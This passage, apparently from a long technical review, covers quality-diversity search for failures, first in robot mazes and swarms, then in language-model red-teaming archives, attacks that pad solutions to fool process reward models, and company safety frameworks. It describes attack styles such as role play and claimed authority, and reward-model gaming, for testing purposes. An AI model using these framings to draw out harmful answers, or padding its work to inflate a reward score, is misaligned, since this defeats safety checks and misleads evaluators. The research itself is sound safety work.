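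Switching between descriptor sets is harder with an archive than with a population. Doncieux and Mouret used their distances to keep a population of robots varied, and a variant that disappears from a population can reappear later. Refiling an archive at every switch would permanently discard some runs, as happens when AURORA recomputes its descriptors. Keeping a separate archive for each set avoids this loss.

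### Two grids for one maze

Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, tested this option with a version of MAP-Elites that has two grids. Each new run competes separately in both, so it can enter one, both or neither. Half of the parents come from each grid.

The simulated robots had to find a way through a maze. One descriptor set was the robot's final position. The other was the direction the robot mostly faced (north, east, south or west) in each of five parts of the run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. The researchers compared 15 search methods on three mazes, with 20 runs of each method per maze and up to a million evaluations per run. They scored all methods on the direction grid, whichever descriptors had guided the search, by adding up the best result in each cell.

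In the easiest maze, searches guided by direction usually came close to the maximum score of 1,024,000, but three of the 20 MAP-Elites runs scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Their grids were full, but many cells held robots that had driven around inside a dead end near the start, facing the right way at the right times.

In the hardest maze, searches guided only by direction almost never reached the goal. Searches guided by final position scored significantly higher, even though the score counted directions. The best method that used both descriptor sets rewarded robots for new final positions, for new patterns of direction and for doing better than robots with similar patterns. It had the highest score in the middle maze. In the hardest maze, its score did not differ significantly from that of the best method using final position alone, but it reached high scores sooner.

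However, two methods guided by final position alone got significantly further through the hardest maze than the combined methods, which put some of their effort into varying directions.

So the axes that guide a search well may differ from the ones a tester wants to read. An axis such as how close the car came to a collision could guide a failure search towards severe failures, while the other axes keep the failures varied. This is consistent with Bossens and Tarapore's warning about axes close to the score, because their patrolling archive had only one descriptor set and such an axis took up a third of it, whereas Pugh and colleagues used theirs in addition to another set.

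The score counted variety in direction, which was one of the two descriptor sets, so these results don't show that a second set uncovers dimensions nobody measured. A stricter test would have scored a third property that guided none of the searches, such as how close the robots drove to the walls.

### Deriving descriptors from a description of the task

Writing several descriptor sets by hand takes time, and people may keep returning to the same ideas. In *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) used a program to generate the descriptors. The task-derived set in the swarm study follows their approach.

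1. The experimenter lists the groups of things in the task, such as robots, gate and walls, and the properties of each that can change, such as position, speed or whether the gate is closing.
2. At every step of the simulation, the program computes the size of each group, the average of each property, the distances within each group and the distances between groups.
3. At the end, it takes the average and the final value of each quantity and adds the length of the run.

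The researchers tried this on three tasks, in which robots had to leave through a gate before it closed, share one charging station, or catch prey. The program computed 10, 10 and 13 quantities for these tasks, which gave 21, 21 and 27 descriptors. The hand-written sets had four descriptors each.

Hand-written descriptors led to slightly better controllers for the gate (p = 0.013) and the charging station (p = 0.025), but the researchers saw no clear difference when they watched the best controllers. The derived set also contained useful quantities that the experts had not listed. In the gate task, the one most closely related to the score was whether the gate was closing at the end of the run.

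One version of the program gave more weight to descriptors related to the score, which concentrated the search on high-scoring regions. Without the weights, the search explored a region of the charging task that every other method had largely ignored. The weighted version produced better controllers for the charging station, but the unweighted one may be better for a tester looking for unsuspected failures.

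The experimenter still writes the description in the first step. If that description omits the wetness of the floor, no descriptor derived from it can record wetness. The formulas also lose information because they average over each group. If one robot stops while nine speed up, the average speed may not change. For the joystick arm, listing the base and each bottle separately would have produced the three distances that together reveal alignment, but putting both bottles in one group would have averaged two of those distances and hidden the alignment.

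### When one team writes every set

This leads to the main objection to descriptor ensembles, which is that several sets written by one team may all omit the same thing. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a probability c that nobody on the team considers some dimension, so that every set omits it. Otherwise each set omits it independently with probability q. The chance that all m sets omit it is then

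$$c + (1 - c)\,q^m$$

The table compares independent sets with sets that have a 20% chance of a shared omission. In both cases, a single set misses the dimension 30% of the time.

| Number of sets | Independent (c = 0, q = 0.3) | Shared omission (c = 0.2, q = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |

When descriptor sets share an omission, a second set helps but a third adds little. With these invented numbers, a team would gain more by adding a set from a different source than by adding another of its own.

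The swarm study gives some support for drawing descriptors from different sources. Its environment archives, whose axes recorded test conditions, contained recovery behaviours that were mostly missing from the other three, whose axes recorded movement. But one team chose both the six conditions and the eight possible states of each robot, from no fault to a halved wheel speed. Any kind of fault the team did not think of is missing from both the archives and the test used to evaluate them. The generic set relies least on anyone's ideas about the task, but it still records only what passes through the robots' sensors and wheels.

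Nobody appears to have measured how re-indexing or descriptor ensembles affect failure search. Bossens and Tarapore, Doncieux and Mouret, Pugh and colleagues, and Gomes and colleagues all searched for robots that performed well. Fontaine and Nikolaidis searched for failures, with separate archives for two pairs of axes, but they report the coverage of each archive and not which failures appeared in only one of them. The driving and walking tests that used several pairs of axes do not show this either.

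A team could compare search strategies by planting ten known faults in a simulated robot and giving each strategy the same 30,000 runs. One strategy would use a single pair of axes, another would use three pairs in turn, and a third would fill three archives in a single search. The team could then count the faults in each archive and in each log. To test the objection about shared blind spots, people who don't know the faults would have to write the descriptors, and a separate team would have to write one of the sets.

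## Failure maps of language models and what their coverage shows

Descriptor sets from one team can all omit the same thing, and so can an axis and an oracle that come from the same source. This is a particular risk in red-teaming, where testers look for prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers and often use another language model to judge those answers. If the judge also sorts the answers into categories, a harm missing from those categories has no cell in the archive and probably gets a low severity rating too.

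### Categories shared by an axis and its judge

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained four small language models to write such prompts and filed the results by risk category and attack style. The 14 risk categories range from violent crimes to false information about elections. The 11 attack styles are ways of presenting a request, such as role play, technical jargon or no disguise. Together they give 154 cells.

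The risk categories are those of Llama Guard 3, a classifier that flags unsafe answers. The same classifier also scores the results:

1. An attacker model writes a prompt for a chosen category and style.
2. The target model answers it.
3. Llama Guard 3 reads both and estimates the probability that the answer is unsafe. This is the severity.
4. Llama Guard 3 also gives each of its 14 categories a probability, and the highest one determines the category.
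5. Another language model determines the style.

The attacker's reward for a prompt x, when asked for category c and style s, is

$$r(c, s, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\,p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x, y)\,\bigr]$$

where y is the target's answer and r(x, y) is the severity. Llama Guard 3 therefore supplies two of the three factors.

Suppose the target writes a convincing but false account of a historical event. The 14 categories cover falsehoods about elections and living people, but not misinformation in general. Llama Guard 3 might assign a probability of 0.05 to the answer being unsafe and 0.3 to the most likely category. With a style probability of 0.9, the reward is about 0.01. An answer that clearly belongs to a listed category might get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.77. (These numbers are invented.) Training would then steer the attackers away from the false history, and the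 archive would drop it as soon as a listed harm reached the same cell.

If Llama Guard 3 rated the answer unsafe, the program would still have to file it under one of the 14 categories. Collapse could then remove it from the archive, but its high severity would make it easy to find in the evaluation log. To find an answer rated safe, a tester would have to rescore the log with a judge that uses a different list of categories.

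Wang and colleagues checked their attack-style labels by keeping the prompts and severity scores and having an independent judge, a different language model, assign the styles again. The summed severity of the elites fell by 2 to 10%, and their method still beat the two other ways of training attackers. This is good evidence that the style axis does not depend on one judge. They did not recheck the risk categories or the severity scores, and they left a systematic comparison of other category lists to future work.

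Their archives filled 96 to 98% of the cells for three target models. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method with nearly the same axes, filled 40 to 66%, so the new search is clearly better at reaching these cells. But these figures include cells with harmless answers. Dividing the summed severity by the number of filled cells gives an average severity of 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.62 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The search started from public test prompts, which filled 12% of the cells for Gemma-2-9B, with an average severity of only about 0.12.

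The attackers also had instructions to write a single one-line question, so a harm that develops over a long conversation would be missing from these archives whatever their axes were.

### A map of how people phrase requests

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) would have had a better chance of finding the false history, since its ten harm categories include misinformation. But it uses those categories only for severity, not as an axis. Its two axes describe how a prompt is phrased. Query indirection runs from a direct request to a metaphor or hypothetical scenario, and authority framing runs from no claimed authority to an administrator or expert. Each axis has 25 intervals, which gives 625 cells.

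Two language models judge each answer in all ten categories, and the severity is the highest score:

$$Q(p) = \max_{c \in C} \text{JudgeScore}_c(p)$$

where p is the prompt and C is the set of categories. The researchers ran MAP-Elites for 15,000 iterations on each of three target models and treated a severity above 0.5 as a vulnerability.

| Target model | Filled cells | Cells above 0.5 | Highest severity | Average severity |
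|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Munshi and colleagues describe the 370 cells as "distinct vulnerability niches". The cells differ in phrasing, but a cell's maximum score doesn't show which harm occurred. A cell scored 0.92 might hold an answer about malware that displaced one about fraud. The 370 cells could contain all ten kinds of harm or only one. One weakness, such as a tendency to comply with any request set in a story, could explain much of the map, just as landings at many positions may have ended at the same edge in the Lunar Lander tests.

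This gap would be easy to fix, because the judges already score each category separately. If the log contains all ten scores for every run, a tester can draw ten maps without any new tests, each showing the worst run for one harm. Some of the maps might be sparse, since the search would have concentrated on whichever harm most easily produced high scores.

The researchers also repeated the search with an ordinary toxicity classifier in place of the ten-category score. They explain that this classifier recognises only about half of the ten harms and performs poorly on harmful content written in a neutral or technical tone. For Llama-3-8B, the number of vulnerable cells fell from 370 to 288, while coverage fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

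### Is GPT-5-Mini "uniformly safe"?

Munshi and colleagues call GPT-5-Mini's map "well-covered but uniformly safe", which is a stronger claim than the map can support. The result is still evidence of robustness. Three other search methods, with 15,000 queries each, also found nothing above 0.5, even though they found many failures in Llama-3-8B.

First, 173 of the 625 cells are empty. The filled cells received about 33 prompts each on average. If one prompt in a hundred within a cell would succeed, 33 random prompts would miss it with probability

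$$0.99^{33} \approx 72\%$$

MAP-Elites does not choose prompts at random, so its chance of a miss could be lower or higher than with random sampling. GPT-5-Mini, the tested model, also wrote the prompt variations, so the search tried only phrasings that GPT-5-Mini could produce.

The axes also do not record the language of a prompt, its topic or the length of the conversation. Each test consisted of a single message and a reply of at most 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that using two dimensions loses information, that they did not test longer conversations and that people should check the judges for bias.

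The results for GPT-OSS-20B show that a map without failures can be misleading. GCG, a method that attaches optimised strings to prompts, filled 217 cells and found no failures, while MAP-Elites filled 227 cells on the same axes and found failures in 146. Higher coverage also did not mean more failures, since another method, PAIR, filled 395 cells but found failures in only 73.

GCG's highest severity on GPT-OSS-20B was exactly 0.50, the same ceiling as for GPT-5-Mini. Munshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-Mini's ceiling reflects a stronger form of alignment, but it may come from the scoring. Their settings give equal weight to the judges' votes and to their average probability. This suggests the formula

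$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{p}$$

where v is the share of judges who vote "unsafe" and p̄ is the average probability. If both judges vote "safe", Q cannot exceed 0.5. On this reading, the map shows that the two judges never agreed that an answer was unsafe. That is still a good result, but the sharp ceiling would be a property of the formula and not of the model.

Maps can also vary between runs. The researchers tested five more models three times each, with 3,000 queries per run. Mistral Large 3 averaged 146 vulnerable cells, with a standard deviation of 77, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95, with a standard deviation of less than 2. A single map of Mistral Large 3 would therefore be a poor guide to where the model is safe.

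Testers who compare maps need to know what an empty cell means. Munshi and colleagues added a defence to Llama-3-8B that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. The number of vulnerable cells fell from 370 to about 107, mostly because the share of cells that were filled fell from 63.0% to 18.7%. Among filled cells, the vulnerable share barely changed, from 93.9% to 91.5%. Whether the defence removed most of the failures or only made them harder to find depends on why the remaining cells are empty. The paper's captions describe blank cells as "safe" on one map and "unexplored" on another.

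### What a coverage figure can guarantee

Shihab and Afrin worked out mathematically what a tester can conclude from coverage. They study process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution. An attack edits a correct solution so that the final answer becomes wrong. Its severity is the resulting increase in score, or zero if the score does not rise.

Their first result, the finite-cell bound, is about an archive with M cells in which developers have repaired some cells. Let g(c) be the worst severity possible in cell c before the repair and g′(c) the worst afterwards. The bound uses four quantities:

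- ρ is the share of cells that were repaired.
- ε is a guaranteed upper limit on the severity in those cells after the repair.
- U is the worst severity in the other cells before the repair.
- ζ is the largest increase that the repair causes in any of the other cells.

Then

$$\max_c g'(c) \le \max\{\varepsilon,\; U + \zeta\}$$

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_c g'(c) \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1 - \rho)(U + \zeta)$$

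and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can have a severity above ε.

Suppose developers repair 96 of 100 cells, with ε = 0.02, U = 0.6 and ζ = 0.1. The average severity is then at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.7, or about 0.05, but the worst case can still be 0.7. Repairing more cells lowers the bound on the average, but lowers the bound on the worst case only if the repairs include the worst remaining cells.

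It is tempting to think that repairing 96% of the cells must reduce the worst severity to about 4% of its original value. Shihab and Afrin prove that no rule of this kind can hold. If g_max is the worst severity before the repair, there is no function h with h(ρ) < 1 that guarantees

$$\max_c g'(c) \le h(\rho)\, g_{\max}$$

A simple case is enough for the proof. Suppose every cell has the same severity and a repair reduces all but one of them to zero. The worst severity stays the same, however many cells there are.

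The guarantee in the finite-cell bound is also hard to obtain. Finding no attack in a cell does not establish ε, because a search gives only a lower bound on the worst severity in that cell.

### The metric-cover bound

A guarantee about the worst case requires knowing how far any possible attack can be from one that testers have checked. Let B be the set of checked attacks and d(z, b) a distance between two attacks. The covering radius is

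$$r = \sup_{z}\, \min_{b \in B}\, d(z, b)$$

which is the largest distance from any possible attack to its nearest checked one. Suppose that no checked attack has a severity above ε and that the severities of two attacks never differ by more than L times their distance. Then no attack can have a severity above

$$\varepsilon + L \cdot r$$

Every attack is within distance r of a checked attack, whose severity is at most ε. Moving that far can add at most L · r, so the severity of any attack is at most ε + L · r. With ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, no attack can have a severity above 0.07.

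The distance is hard to choose. If testers compute it from the axes alone, two attacks with the same descriptors are zero distance apart. If an unmeasured dimension gives them different severities, no finite L satisfies the condition and the bound fails. Shihab and Afrin make the same point about their own grid. Two edits in one cell may differ greatly in meaning, and entirely new kinds of edit may fall outside the grid, so a radius computed from the cells doesn't limit the variation inside them. The distance also has to account for the original mathematical problem.

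They illustrated the formula with values for a real reward model. Their grid had 25 cells, covering five kinds of edit at five sizes. They counted a distance of 1 between different kinds, plus up to 1 for the difference in size, and used ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46. Checking either the 5 or the 20 worst cells gave a value of 0.48, apparently because at least one kind of edit remained unchecked in both cases. Checking all 25 gave 0.02.

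By the same formula, five well-chosen cells would do better than those twenty. The middle size of each kind is at most 0.5 from any other cell of that kind, so checking these five gives 0.02 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.25. None of these values is a guarantee, because the researchers took L from the largest difference they observed, and a larger one may exist.

### A field with known severities

To see how coverage relates to the worst case, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial archive of 24 × 24 = 576 cells. They gave every cell a fixed severity, with a few dangerous regions and many harmless ones, and scaled the values so the worst was 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and they counted every cell it reached as repaired, with a remaining severity of 0.017.

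| Tests | Coverage | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

Between 500 and 1,000 tests, coverage rose by 27 percentage points, but the worst case did not improve. At 96% coverage, about 23 cells remained uncovered, and one of them had a severity of 0.62, where the tempting rule would have given about 0.06.

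This exercise confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real repairs, since the researchers set the repaired cells to a low value themselves. The setup was also unusually favorable to the archive because each cell had only one severity, so reaching a cell revealed everything in it. In a real archive, the search can find a mild attack in a cell and miss a severe one in the same cell, even at 100% coverage.

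### Many cells and one weakness

With real reward models, the number of failing cells was a poor guide to how serious the problem was. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found attacks that raised the score in 10 of the 25 cells, by up to 0.294. For a model from RLHFlow, it found them in all 25 cells, but the largest rise was only 0.005.

The ten cells for the Qwen model also seem to reflect mostly one weakness. The tests averaged the scores of all the steps in a solution, so adding harmless-looking steps with high scores can hide a bad one. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, adding m steps with an average of ū changes the overall average by

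$$\frac{m}{k + m}\,(\bar{u} - \bar{r})$$

Adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.7 raises the overall score by 0.1. In a control experiment, Shihab and Afrin used five plainer edits, all of which made the final answer wrong. All 47 successful attacks came from the two edits that added padding. When they used the lowest step score instead of the average, the number of successful attacks on the Qwen model fell from 44 to 1, because adding steps cannot raise the lowest score.

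An attempt to test a third reward model, Skywork-o1, produced a map with no failures because the program could not read the model's scores and recorded zero every time. Shihab and Afrin excluded the result, but on a map of failing cells it would have looked the same as perfect robustness.

Shihab and Afrin then retrained the Qwen model on attacks from the archive. Attacks had succeeded on 8 of 54 test problems before retraining. Afterwards they succeeded on 2 to 4, depending on the training run, and the largest rise in score shrank from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Training on the same number of attacks from random search, exhaustive search or a list of only the strongest attacks reduced the count to 2. Training on correct solutions alone changed nothing. They conclude that the adversarial training, not the archive's diversity, produced the improvement.

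That conclusion fits the data, but diversity had little chance to help in this experiment because all 20 successful attacks available for the repair were of one kind, verification padding. An archive with several separate faults might have been more useful for training than a list of the strongest attacks, but this experiment can't show whether it would have been. The grid was also so small that exhaustive search could try every cell for each problem.

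### Looking for risks outside the list

Safety benchmarks, like red-teaming archives, often start from a fixed list of harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that most benchmarks test predefined types of risk with predetermined triggers. It counts only two that address entirely unforeseen behaviour and recommends sustained investment in more open-ended methods.

AI companies' safety policies have the same gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies' published safety frameworks, which are plans for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. They did this for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. One criterion was whether the company commits to running a process before release to find risks that nobody has yet identified.

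Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on this criterion, and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions possible tests for "emerging risks", but no company commits to a process for finding them. OpenAI scored highest for covering known risks, at 63%, but scored 0% on this criterion.

The scores cover companies' written commitments, not what they do. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in research from 2022, but this did not count because the assessment considered only the frameworks. The assessment also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026. Such a written commitment is possible, because an earlier OpenAI framework set up a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk and described the existing list as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

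Companies did somewhat better on looking for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored highest, at 50% each, for having a process to identify them. Meta also scored 75% for its plans to add new risks, which could include entirely new categories, to its assessments. But Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's process starts only when a model can carry out a complete threat scenario, so it may miss harmful abilities that fall short of that.
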